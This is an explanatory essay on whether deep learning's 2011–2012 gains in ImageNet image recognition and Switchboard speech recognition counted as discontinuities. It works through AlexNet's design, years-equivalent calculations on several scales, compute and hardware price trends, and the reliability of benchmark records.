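# Deep learning's jump in image and speech recognition: how much was owed to algorithms, and why other fields may differ

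## The question and what would count as a jump

Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers of simple units. A computer sets the strengths of the connections between units by working through examples. In 2011 and 2012, these networks overtook older methods of speech and image recognition by unusually wide margins. People who study progress in computing still disagree about whether the gains came from better algorithms or mostly from faster computers and larger datasets, and about whether other fields will see similar gains.

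Sarah Constantin set out the question in January 2017, in a survey on her blog. She gathered record scores on various tasks and looked for a break in each series when deep learning arrived. She found breaks in image and speech recognition, but none in strategy games (chess and Go) or natural language processing (programs that handle written text). Machine translation was unclear because the scoring methods differed, and arcade games were unclear because there was no record from before deep learning to compare with.

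She was not sure that the jumps in images and speech went "above and beyond returns to processing power". She suggested that networks do best on sensory data because they mimic the brain's sensory cortex, but she called this explanation speculative.

Her survey first claimed that image recognition was slowing down, because each year added fewer percentage points of accuracy. In a follow-up of February 2017 she explained that this was a mistake, because accuracy cannot pass 100% and the raw gains must therefore shrink however fast the field moves. If the error rate falls from 32% to 16%, then to 8% and 4%, accuracy rises by 16 points, then 8, then 4, although the errors halve every time. She switched to the negative logarithm of the error rate, which turns steady halving into a straight line. Her correction describes the ImageNet record, the main one in image recognition, as roughly linear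 from 2010 to 2016 with a discontinuity in 2012, while the follow-up describes the same record only as looking linear. Those are different findings, and seven yearly points are not many for telling them apart by eye.

### The basic terms

Machine-learning contests keep the examples that a program learns from (the training data) apart from the examples that decide its score (the test data). Otherwise, a program could score perfectly by storing every training photograph and its label, yet fail to recognise a chair in a new photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010, did this. The organisers released labelled photographs for training and others without labels for testing, and entrants sent their programs' labels for the test photographs to a server for scoring. *Very Deep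 Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports that the 2012 edition had 1.3 million training images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 categories.

The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. Each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. If the label is "strawberry" and the program's five guesses are bowl, spoon, strawberry, table and cream, the answer counts as correct.

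The older image recognisers had two parts. An engineer wrote a fixed procedure that reduced each photograph to a list of measurements, called features, and a simple classifier learned from examples how to weigh them. For bicycles, the procedure might count the edges running in each direction in each part of the picture, and the classifier would learn which counts indicate a bicycle. In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun (2016) traced this arrangement to the late 1950s and contrasted it with deep learning, where the entire machine is trainable. Such a machine learns its features from photographs, so no engineer has to design them. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to small arrangements of edges, and the third to combinations that match parts of familiar objects.

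A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image or sound. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 0, 7, 0, and the 7 marks an edge. The filter would find the same edge anywhere in the row, so the network does not have to learn to detect edges separately at each position. It also has far fewer weights to learn, because a 5-by-5 filter has only 25, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 200-by-200 image has 40,000.

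Before 2011, the standard speech recogniser was the Gaussian mixture system. It cut a recording into short slices, described each slice by a set of numbers, and used a sum of bell curves for each speech sound to score how well the slice matched it. For example, if the only number were the frequency where most of the slice's energy lies, the curves for "s" might peak at 5 and 7 kilohertz to allow for different speakers. A slice at 6.9 kilohertz would then score high for "s", and one at 1 kilohertz would score close to zero. The system combined these scores with a hidden Markov model, a table of probabilities for one sound following another, to find the most likely sequence of words. The 2011 systems that Constantin singled out kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the bell curves with a deep network.

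Word error rate, the usual measure in speech recognition, is the number of words wrongly inserted, dropped or substituted, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the program transcribes it as "the cat sat on a mat now", it has substituted one word and inserted another. Two errors in six spoken words give an error rate of 33%.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates it for AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Processing one image took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each of which is two operations. OpenAI tripled that count to include the backward pass, in which the program adjusts the weights. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the set, the total is nearly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. As a check, OpenAI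 also estimated the total from the hardware. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, and assuming they ran at a third of their rated speed gives almost the same number.

### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity, or jump, is a single advance worth several years of progress at the earlier rate on the same measure. Its size, the years-equivalent, is the number of extra years the old trend would have needed to reach the new result. The research group AI Impacts gives an example in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. A record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the device arrived 95 years early.

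AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a moderate discontinuity as an advance worth ten to a hundred years of progress, and a large one as an advance worth at least a hundred. These thresholds suit bridge spans and warship sizes, where the records go back centuries. They are a severe test for a contest that was two years old in 2012, and an advance that falls well short of them can still be large by the standards of people working in the field.

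The result of the calculation depends heavily on the baseline. AI Impacts required at least two earlier points before it would measure a discontinuity, and called one robust only if a researcher judged that the new point clearly left an established trend. ImageNet before 2012 just meets the minimum, and AI Impacts conceded in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* that the shape of the earlier curve was entirely ambiguous. The task also changed somewhat over those years. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 321 of the 1,000 categories changed in 2011, when the organisers dropped some that were hard to localise to one part of a picture, such as "New Zealand beach".

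The other choice is the scale, which matters for the reason Constantin ran into. Suppose an error rate falls from 50% to 45% in one year and to 30% in the next. Measured in percentage points, the second year brought three years' worth of progress at the first year's rate, so the result came two years early. On a logarithmic scale, it came almost three years early. On the reciprocal of the error rate, which AI Impacts also considered plausible, it came four years early.

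### Four separate claims

People arguing about 2012 tend to conflate four claims: that performance departed from its earlier trend, that the departure was larger than extra computing power and data can explain, that other fields had no such departure, and that the brain's layout explains the difference between fields. Any of the first three can be true without the others.

Identifying a break in the record requires a series of best scores on one unchanging test, long enough to show a trend. But the best score can come from any method, so the record can rise smoothly while one method stalls and another takes over. A contributor to the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* (2021) raised this objection to AI Impacts. The contributor argued that Go programs based on tree search (trying out many lines of play) had stagnated, and that drawing a line through their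 ratings up to AlphaGo, the deep-learning program that followed, hides that the old approach never reached AlphaGo's level. If that is right, a smooth record is weak evidence that a new method was unimportant, though it is still good evidence that someone extrapolating the record would not have been surprised.

Experiments can test whether the break was larger than computing power and data explain. The cleanest experiment trains the old and new methods on the same examples and compares their errors. Researchers can also give the old method more examples until it matches the new one; the multiple it needs is the new method's data-equivalent gain. ImageNet's rules partly controlled for these factors. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out that every group trained on the same data and faced the same held-out test, but the rules did not equalise computing power. To control for computing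 power, researchers have to run old and new methods on equal computing budgets, or estimate statistically how much of the improvement across many systems is associated with larger budgets.

Even a perfect experiment may not yield a single figure for the algorithm's share. Imagine an old method with an error rate of 30% on one computer and 29% on a hundred, and a new method with 35% on one computer and 15% on a hundred. The new method is 5 points worse on one computer but 14 points better on a hundred, while the extra computers alone improve the old method by only one point. The fall from 30% to 15% needed both the new method and the extra computers, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit. Constantin made a similar point about games when she wrote that deep learning matters because it provides a way to turn cheaper computing into better performance. Any figure for algorithmic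 progress in the strict sense, the improvement that remains when training compute and training data are held fixed, therefore has to include the levels at which they were fixed.

Comparing other fields requires the same kind of record, with the same measure before and after deep learning arrived. Without it, missing data is easy to mistake for the absence of a jump. Constantin called the results for translation and arcade games "unclear" because of gaps in the data, so that label is little evidence about the methods. Her question-answering series includes neural networks only from 2014, which left at most three years for a jump to appear before she wrote.

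The claim that deep learning helps more in fields with a biological template needs the most evidence. A biological template is a known brain structure that does the task and whose layout the algorithm imitates. Constantin's pattern fits this claim, but with only two clear jumps and two clear absences, it also fits explanations based on any other property that photographs and recordings share and that chess positions and sentences lack. Better evidence would come from cases where the explanations predict different results, such as a deep learning jump in a field with no sensory counterpart in the brain, or a network that does as well on images without the cortex-like layout.

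### The price of computing and the amount used

Constantin's doubt about processing power can mean two things. One concerns the hardware trend, which is the growth in the computing power that a given sum buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures this as calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a GPU, a graphics chip that performs many calculations at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the figure doubled about every two and a half years.

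From 2010, the computing power that researchers used grew much faster than the amount a fixed budget could buy. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Up to 2010 it doubled about every 21 months, roughly in step with Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. After that it doubled in under six months. At the post-2010 rates, a fixed budget buys less than twice as much computing power after two years, while the typical milestone system uses about eighteen times as much.

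The early part of that record includes only 19 systems over nearly six decades. For the period after 2012, OpenAI estimated a doubling time of only 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to OpenAI's smaller sample and its use of a single trend, whereas they see a separate trend for a group of very large models starting in late 2015. They found faster growth in training compute from the start of the deep learning era but no sudden jump, and their results barely change whether the era begins in 2010 or 2012.

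OpenAI said the two trends diverged mainly because researchers found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, though custom chips also helped. It added that few people used GPUs for machine learning before 2012. A team that switched to GPUs could gain a great deal of computing power at once, even in a year when prices hardly changed. Anyone who used Moore's law alone to estimate how much hardware contributed to the 2012 result would therefore credit the algorithm with gains that came from a larger computing budget.

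The gap has persisted. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then rose steeply as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to faster chips (a factor of 1.41 a year), more chips (1.69) and longer training runs (1.53). On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for roughly a quarter of the total, and the rest came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

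## Benchmark records in image recognition

Most arguments about 2012 rely on the ImageNet record. Russakovsky and colleagues list the best score of each of the 21 teams that entered its first three contests. In 2010, a group from the electronics company NEC and two American universities won with a top-5 error of 28.2%, and the highest error was 78.7%. Xerox's European research centre came second with 33.6%, then won in 2011 with 25.8%. In 2012, a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet and scored 16.4%.

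The table gives the winning errors among entries trained only on photographs the organisers supplied. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. The 2015 figure comes from a 2016 commentary on the AlexNet paper with the same title, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | – |
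| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Ensemble including 152-layer networks | 3.6% | 46% |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 both used fixed features and a simple classifier. NEC's 2010 program described small patches of each photograph by their texture and the directions of their edges. Xerox's 2011 program used Fisher vectors, which are long lists of numbers recording how the patches in one photograph differ from a typical mixture of patches. Fisher vectors were the standard approach by 2012, when all five of AlexNet's rivals either used them or extended Xerox's method.

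The best of those rivals, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, had an error rate of 26.2%. The official results published by ImageNet (2012) list two AlexNet entries, at 16.4% and 15.3%. The AlexNet team's paper compares ISI's result with the 15.3% entry, which was also trained on photographs from outside the contest's training set. The 16.4% entry used only the contest's set, so the like-for-like gap is 9.8 percentage points.

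A gap that large cannot be due to chance in the choice of test photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the test set and rescored the leading entries on each one. They put AlexNet's error rate between 16.0% and 16.8%, and ISI's between 25.7% and 26.7%, with 99.9% confidence.

### How AlexNet worked

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights in eight layers, five of them convolutional. The team scaled every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and subtracted the average brightness of the training set. The network learned everything else from the colour values of the pixels.

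The first layer moves 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, across the image in steps of four pixels. Four more convolutional layers follow, with 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. After some of these layers, a pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of an edge or shape matters less. The next two layers have 4,096 units each, and every unit receives input from the entire layer before it. The last layer has one unit for each of the 1,000 categories, and the program converts their outputs into probabilities.

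The first fully connected layer has most of the weights. Each convolutional layer has at most 1% of the total, yet Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of them made the results worse, and concluded that depth mattered.

To train the network, the program looks at 128 photographs at a time, compares its predictions with the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Three techniques made this workable for such a large network:

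- **Rectified linear units.** Each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Older units squeezed their output into a fixed range, so their response flattened out for large inputs and learning slowed down. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a four-layer network with the new units reached 25% training error six times faster than one with the old units.
- **Random crops and reflections.** The program trained on random 224-by-224 patches of each photograph and on their mirror images. This multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, although the copies were very similar to one another.
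- **Dropout.** In the first two fully connected layers, the program switched off each unit with a probability of one half every time it looked at an example. A unit could then not rely on particular other units being present, which made it harder for the network to memorise the training set. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

The team measured the effects of some other design choices separately. Using two GPUs allowed twice as many filters in most convolutional layers and lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points. A rule that made neighbouring filters compete lowered it by another 1.2 points, and letting the pooling neighbourhoods overlap lowered it by 0.3. Even if these effects are additive, they total 2.7 points, well short of AlexNet's lead over ISI.

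The rest probably came from the network's size and the techniques that made it possible. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units, and that without the random crops they would have had to use much smaller networks. These techniques are algorithmic improvements, but much of their value came from letting the team use more computing power. The team also expected better results simply from "waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

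### Calculating the size of the jump

Written out as a formula, AI Impacts' calculation is:

years-equivalent = (gain over the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

The record raw error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. At the 2010–2011 pace, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet arrived 2.9 years early.

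The other two scales apply the same formula to transformed error rates. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, one unit is a halving of the error. The fall from 28.2% to 25.8% is 0.128 of a halving, and the fall from 25.8% to 16.4% is 0.654 of one. The reciprocal scale uses one divided by the error rate, which is the average number of photographs per mistake. This rises from 3.55 to 3.88, then to 6.10.

| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress | Years-equivalent |
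|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (halvings) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These are the three, four and six years that AI Impacts reports, all short of its ten-year threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) therefore lists AlexNet among the cases where the researchers found no robust discontinuity. This is compatible with the break Constantin saw in the same results, because she was looking for a visible change in a graph, and a year that brings four to seven years' worth of progress is easy to see.

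AI Impacts' threshold was also nearly out of reach in this contest. To be ten years early after one year, an entry needed eleven years' worth of progress, which is 26.4 percentage points on the raw scale. AI Impacts correctly found that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump, but on that scale even a program that made no mistakes would have failed the test, because the 2011 record error rate was only 25.8%. An entry needed an error rate of 9.7% or less to pass on the logarithmic scale, and 13.3% or less on the reciprocal scale.

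### How much depends on the baseline

The earlier rate of progress is calculated from only two contests, so a small change in either result changes it a lot. If Xerox's 2011 error rate had been one point worse, at 26.8%, the earlier rate would be 1.4 points a year, and AlexNet would be 6.4 years early on the raw scale instead of 2.9. If Xerox had scored one point better, AlexNet would be only 1.5 years early. An ordinary difference between two good entries can therefore change the estimate by a factor of four, more than the choice of scale does.

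After the 2011 revision, the organisers replaced some categories again before the 2012 contest. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the results comparable, because the number of categories and the amount of training data stayed about the same.

The AlexNet paper also reports a test of a network on the 2010 photographs. Its error rate was 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best earlier method and 28.2% for the winner of the 2010 contest. If the 25.7% counts as a 2011 result, the jump on this unchanged test is 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years, depending on the scale. These figures are only slightly smaller than those from the contest, so the new categories did not create the break.

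AI Impacts compares each result with the best earlier result from any method. Comparing AlexNet with the older methods alone is also reasonable, and gives a much larger jump. The best error from those methods fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, or one point a year. At that rate, they would have needed another 9.8 years to reach AlexNet's 16.4% on the raw scale, 13 on the logarithmic scale and 17 on the reciprocal scale. This calculation subtracts no elapsed time, because AlexNet and ISI competed in the same contest. With this baseline, AlexNet meets AI Impacts' threshold on every scale except the raw one, where it just misses.

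This probably exaggerates how badly the older methods had stalled. The team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA told the organisers that its new training strategy was about 2% better than the previous year's on the validation photographs, which teams use to check their programs before the final test. Yet Xerox's test error rose from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012. The University of Amsterdam reported an error about 8% lower than its 2011 system's on validation photographs, but its test error fell only from 31.0% to 29.6%. The most likely explanation is that the 2012 test was somewhat harder. If so, the older methods were still improving slowly, and AlexNet's score understates its advance over 2011.

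The results of individual teams also suggest that the older methods were approaching a limit. ISI's group cut its error rate faster than the overall record fell, from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, but it was catching up with a known method and finished level with its competitors. Four of the five 2012 entries using older methods had error rates between 26.2% and 29.6%.

Other teams adopted the new method almost at once. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* shows that only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012, far ahead of the rest, and that nearly every entry used it in 2013. Twenty-four teams took part in 2013, more than in the previous three contests combined, and at least seven of them beat AlexNet's 16.4%. Other groups could copy the Toronto entry and improve on it within a year, so the advance did not depend on some peculiarity of that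 entry.

The error rate fell by a larger fraction of what remained in 2014 and in 2015 than it did in 2012. Progress became permanently faster, rather than jumping once and then continuing at the old rate. Grace found the same pattern in several of her historical cases. The first ceramic superconductor, in 1986, was barely above the existing temperature trend, and the large jump came a year later with a related material. She comments that the new technology brought a new rate of progress more than a single leap. The image recognition record also fits a change of slope in 2012 better than a jump, although two contests before AlexNet are too few to measure the old slope well.

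### Handwritten digits and earlier contests

Neural networks had been reading handwriting for more than two decades before AlexNet. LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories developed convolutional networks for handwritten digits from 1988, and cash machines later used them to read cheques. The standard test for this task is MNIST, a set of small greyscale images. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that the best error rate on MNIST was under 0.3%, close to human performance.

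MNIST is a poor benchmark for detecting a jump. Neural networks were already competitive on it in the 1990s, so its record contains no sudden switch from older methods, and by 2012 very little error was left to remove. The record does show that the basic design of these networks was old. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that convolutional networks had required too much computation to apply to large, detailed photographs, and that collections of millions of labelled images had only recently become available.

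GPU-trained networks had also won contests before September 2012. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland published a fast GPU implementation of convolutional networks in 2011. They won several smaller competitions with such networks, including one on traffic signs the same year. AlexNet's designers compare their method of dividing a network between two chips with the "columnar" networks of Cireşan's group.

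None of these winning networks competed on ImageNet, but their wins show that AlexNet was not the first sign that large convolutional networks worked. The method had been improving for some time on smaller images and narrower tasks, so the improvement on ImageNet can't all be credited to AlexNet. Someone who had followed the earlier contests would have had less reason to be surprised by its result.

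Grace describes a similar case in transport. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record reflected many years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes all at once. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first plane, with enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. In image recognition, the equivalent of range was the ability to train a large network on 1.2 million photographs in a reasonable time. On this reading, the jump in the ImageNet record is real, but the underlying method improved more smoothly than the record did.

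### Finding objects as well as naming them

In object detection, a harder task than classification, the program has to draw a box around every object of certain kinds and name each one. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half the area the two boxes cover together. The usual score is mean average precision, which is high only if the program finds most objects with few false alarms. ImageNet adopted these rules, with small changes, from PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller benchmark.

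Entropic Thoughts' plots show that detection performance barely improved for several years before deep learning, then began to rise in 2012 or 2013. The post was written to present the graphs and contains little analysis, so it is better evidence for the general trend than for exact dates.

The years-equivalent is almost meaningless when the earlier record is flat. If a score has been rising by half a point a year and then rises by ten points in one year, the formula gives a jump of 19 years. If the earlier rise was a tenth of a point a year, the same ten-point rise gives a jump of 99 years. If there was no earlier progress, the formula divides by zero. Detection could therefore appear to have a far bigger discontinuity than classification even if deep learning helped both equally.

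The best-known early detector based on deep learning was R-CNN, by Ross Girshick and colleagues. It first picks out regions of a photograph that might contain an object, then runs a convolutional network on each region. R-CNN scored 31.4% on ImageNet's detection test, compared with 22.6% for the University of Amsterdam's entry, which had won the 2013 contest.

R-CNN had the advantage of also training on photographs from the classification contest. Russakovsky and colleagues report that adding those photographs raised the score of NEC's 2013 detector by 1.3 points and that of Amsterdam's 2014 detector by 3.4. Even the larger gain is less than half of R-CNN's 8.8-point lead. That lead also understates the difference between old and new methods, since the 2013 winner already used a convolutional network to rescore its results.

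The 2012 contest had an intermediate task, in which programs named one object in each photograph and drew a box around it. AlexNet got 34.2% of the photographs wrong, and the next best team, from Oxford, got 50.0% wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues note that AlexNet's method for placing the box was the weaker of the two. It led because it was better at recognising what was in the picture, and this advantage carried over to a task the network had not been specially designed for.

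### Do researchers' incentives smooth the curve?

The argument so far assumes that benchmark records measure how good the methods were. Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, argues that these records can hide important advances. Researchers want to claim a new record, and once they have it they have less reason to keep tuning, so a major advance can appear as a tiny step.

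Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. The paper that introduced it lowered the best top-5 error on ImageNet only slightly, from 4.94% to 4.82%. Yet he says removing it from current networks would make them much worse, even after retuning everything else. He suspects that its inventors stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record. He thinks there are exceptions when a large improvement is easy to obtain, and that ResNet, the design behind the winning entry of 2015, is probably one.

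One reader of the post objected that such incentives add points to a smooth curve but did not think they prevent jumps. Another saw no reason for the incentives to change in future, since many people will always be competing for small improvements in a mature technology. If that is right, progress in a crowded field really is smooth, and forecasters can rely on it being so.

Greenblatt's argument is weaker for the annual contest than for published papers. Contestants did not know what their rivals would score that year, so they had no obvious point at which to stop. AlexNet's team beat the previous record by 9.4 points. The argument matters more for comparing 2012 with later years. If the small gains of those years hide advances as important as batch normalisation, then AlexNet stands out partly because a large gain was easy to show at the time.

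### ImageNet after the contest

The annual contest ended in 2017. According to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), a system first passed the human benchmark in 2015. That benchmark was based on one person labelling photographs, so it is a poor guide to how well people in general would do. Researchers kept using the 2012 photographs to compare new systems, but the improvements became gradual.

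The average score had long hidden large differences between categories. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result for each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014. At least one program made no mistakes on 121 of the 1,000 categories, but the best accuracy on the hardest category was only 59%. Difficult categories included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant". Further progress had to come increasingly from hard categories like these.

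Wrong labels limit how low the measured error rate can go. Suppose 1% of the test photographs are labeled as something that is not in the picture. A perfect program would still have a measured error of about 1%. If a program's true error fell from 4% to 2%, 1% and 0.5%, its measured error would fall from about 5% to 3%, 2% and 1.5%. The true error halves each time, but measured progress seems to slow down, even on Constantin's logarithmic scale.

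The leading systems have been close to that floor for years. One commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that the image model Florence had passed 99% top-5 accuracy, and had reached 97% without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. At that level, a difference of a few tenths of a point may reflect mistakes in the labels as much as differences between programs. Greenblatt called the ImageNet record "mostly meaningless" by then.

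Researchers have also used the dataset to measure the cost of reaching a fixed accuracy. AI Index reports that in October 2017 it cost $2,323 in rented computing to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy, which no contest entry had reached before 2014. By September 2018 it could be done for slightly over $12.

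## Benchmark records in speech recognition

The ImageNet record had only two points before AlexNet. Speech recognition records go back to the 1990s, so they should give a better idea of the earlier trend. They are still an imperfect guide, because researchers changed the test recordings several times and a program's error rate depends heavily on who is talking and how casually.

The longest record is for telephone conversations. Switchboard is a collection of calls in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. CallHome is a smaller collection of calls between friends and relatives. In March 2000 the US standards agency NIST tested speech recognition programs on Hub5'00, a set of calls from both collections that researchers have used ever since. Its Switchboard part has 40 speakers and lasts 2.1 hours.

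The table gives the best results. The 1995 and 1997 figures come from ISIP, a university speech research group. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviews the results up to its own. The later figures come from *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016), *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) and *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021).

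| Year | Word error rate | Test recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | Early Switchboard test |
| 1997 | 35.1% | Switchboard-II, a later set of calls |
| 2000 (Cambridge University) | 19.3% | Hub5'00, Switchboard part |
| 2004 (IBM) | 15.2% | RT-04, NIST's 2004 telephone test |
| 2014 (IBM) | 10.4% | Hub5'00, Switchboard part |
| 2015 (IBM) | 8.0% | Hub5'00, Switchboard part |
| 2016 (IBM) | 6.6% | Hub5'00, Switchboard part |
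| 2016 (Microsoft) | 5.8% | Hub5'00, Switchboard part |
| 2017 (Microsoft) | 5.1% | Hub5'00, Switchboard part |
| 2021 (IBM) | 4.3% | Hub5'00, Switchboard part |

The last figure was still the best published result in early 2022. Only the Hub5'00 rows are directly comparable, and a single trend line through the whole table would be misleading in two places.

The steep fall in error rates in the late 1990s is partly due to easier recordings. In 1997 the company Dragon had an error rate of 48.9% on Switchboard-II and CallHome calls combined. When Dragon later ran its 1998 program on both parts of Hub5'00, the error rate was 30.0% (NIST, 2000). A year's work is unlikely to have removed almost two-fifths of the errors, so the 2000 test was probably much easier than the 1997 one.

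The 2004 figure has the opposite problem, because RT-04 is harder for programs than the Switchboard part of Hub5'00. A 2017 IBM system had an error rate of 7.7% on RT-04 and 5.5% on the Switchboard part. Comparing 15.2% in 2004 with 8.0% in 2015 therefore exaggerates the progress. On RT-04, IBM's error rate fell from 15.2% in 2004 to 7.7% in 2017 and 5.2% in 2021.

### Had progress stalled before 2011?

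According to *Learning string edit distance*, speech recognition programs in the summer of 1996 had error rates above 45% on Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone conversations, but below 5% on speech read aloud. By 2011, there was therefore little room for a jump in accuracy on read speech.

Recognition of broadcast news was still improving at the end of the 1990s. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) reported in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the lowest error rate fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year, though NIST used new broadcasts for each test. *Information Extraction from Broadcast News* reported an error rate below 10% for scripted news, but conversation or background noise could push it above 40%.

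NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone calls in 2002, 2003 and 2004, but the tests in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered only meetings. A chart of NIST's results therefore has no new points for telephone speech in the seven years before deep learning, and this gap is easy to mistake for a plateau.

Some evidence suggests that the older method had stalled. In 2015, Saon and colleagues described 2004 as the height of Gaussian mixture technology. They also wrote that by 2015 many groups could easily reach word error rates of 12–14% on Switchboard with deep networks in much simpler systems. This suggests that the best Gaussian mixture systems had not improved much beyond that level, but the evidence is indirect and includes no figure for any year between 2004 and 2011.

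### How fast the error rate fell

The next table shows the speed of progress on the logarithmic scale, in halvings of the error rate per year. Each row compares two results on the same recordings.

| Test recordings | Period | Error rate | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00, both parts | 1998–2000 | 30.0% to 25.4% | 0.12 |
| Hub5'00, Switchboard part | 2000–2015 | 19.3% to 8.0% | 0.08 |
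| Hub5'00, Switchboard part | 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 0.32 |
| Hub5'00, Switchboard part | 2017–2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 0.06 |
| RT-04 | 2004–2017 | 15.2% to 7.7% | 0.08 |
| RT-04 | 2017–2021 | 7.7% to 5.2% | 0.14 |

The first row probably overstates the earlier rate, because it compares Dragon's 1998 system with the best system of 2000, and Dragon was behind the leaders in 1997. The 2000–2015 and 2004–2017 rows each cover years before and after deep learning, so they can't show whether the rate changed in 2011.

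Comparing progress before and after 2011 requires an error rate for that year on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) wrote in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* that error rates had been 14% "just a few years ago". If the error rate was 14% in 2011, it fell by 0.04 halvings a year from 2000 to 2011 and by 0.24 a year from 2011 to 2017, almost six times as fast.

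The true error rate in 2011 may have been lower. If the ratio of the error rate on RT-04 to that on Switchboard was the same for the 2004 system as for IBM's 2017 system, the 2004 system's 15.2% would correspond to about 11% on Switchboard. Using 11% for 2011, the rate of progress was 0.07 before that year and 0.18 after it, or two and a half times as fast. The 2011 error rate was probably not much below 11%, because IBM's best published result in 2014 was still 10.4%. Progress became considerably faster after 2011 on either assumption, but the size of the change is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

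### The method jumped before the record did

Microsoft researchers described the first deep network for this task in 2011, and Saon and colleagues credit them with demonstrating the large gain over Gaussian mixtures. Their system made about a third fewer errors than a comparable Gaussian mixture system that went through each recording once. But it only matched the best systems of the time, which went through each recording several times, so it did not break the record by a wide margin.

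A multi-pass system transcribes a recording roughly, uses the result to adjust itself to the speaker's voice, and then transcribes the recording again. In the 1995 test, adapting to the speaker lowered the best error rate from 50% to 43%. Multi-pass systems often combine several models as well.

Cutting errors by a third is 0.58 of a halving, or 8 to 14 years of progress at the pre-2011 rates estimated above, so the method itself made a large jump. The record barely moved that year because it already benefited from all the adjustments engineers had built around the older method.

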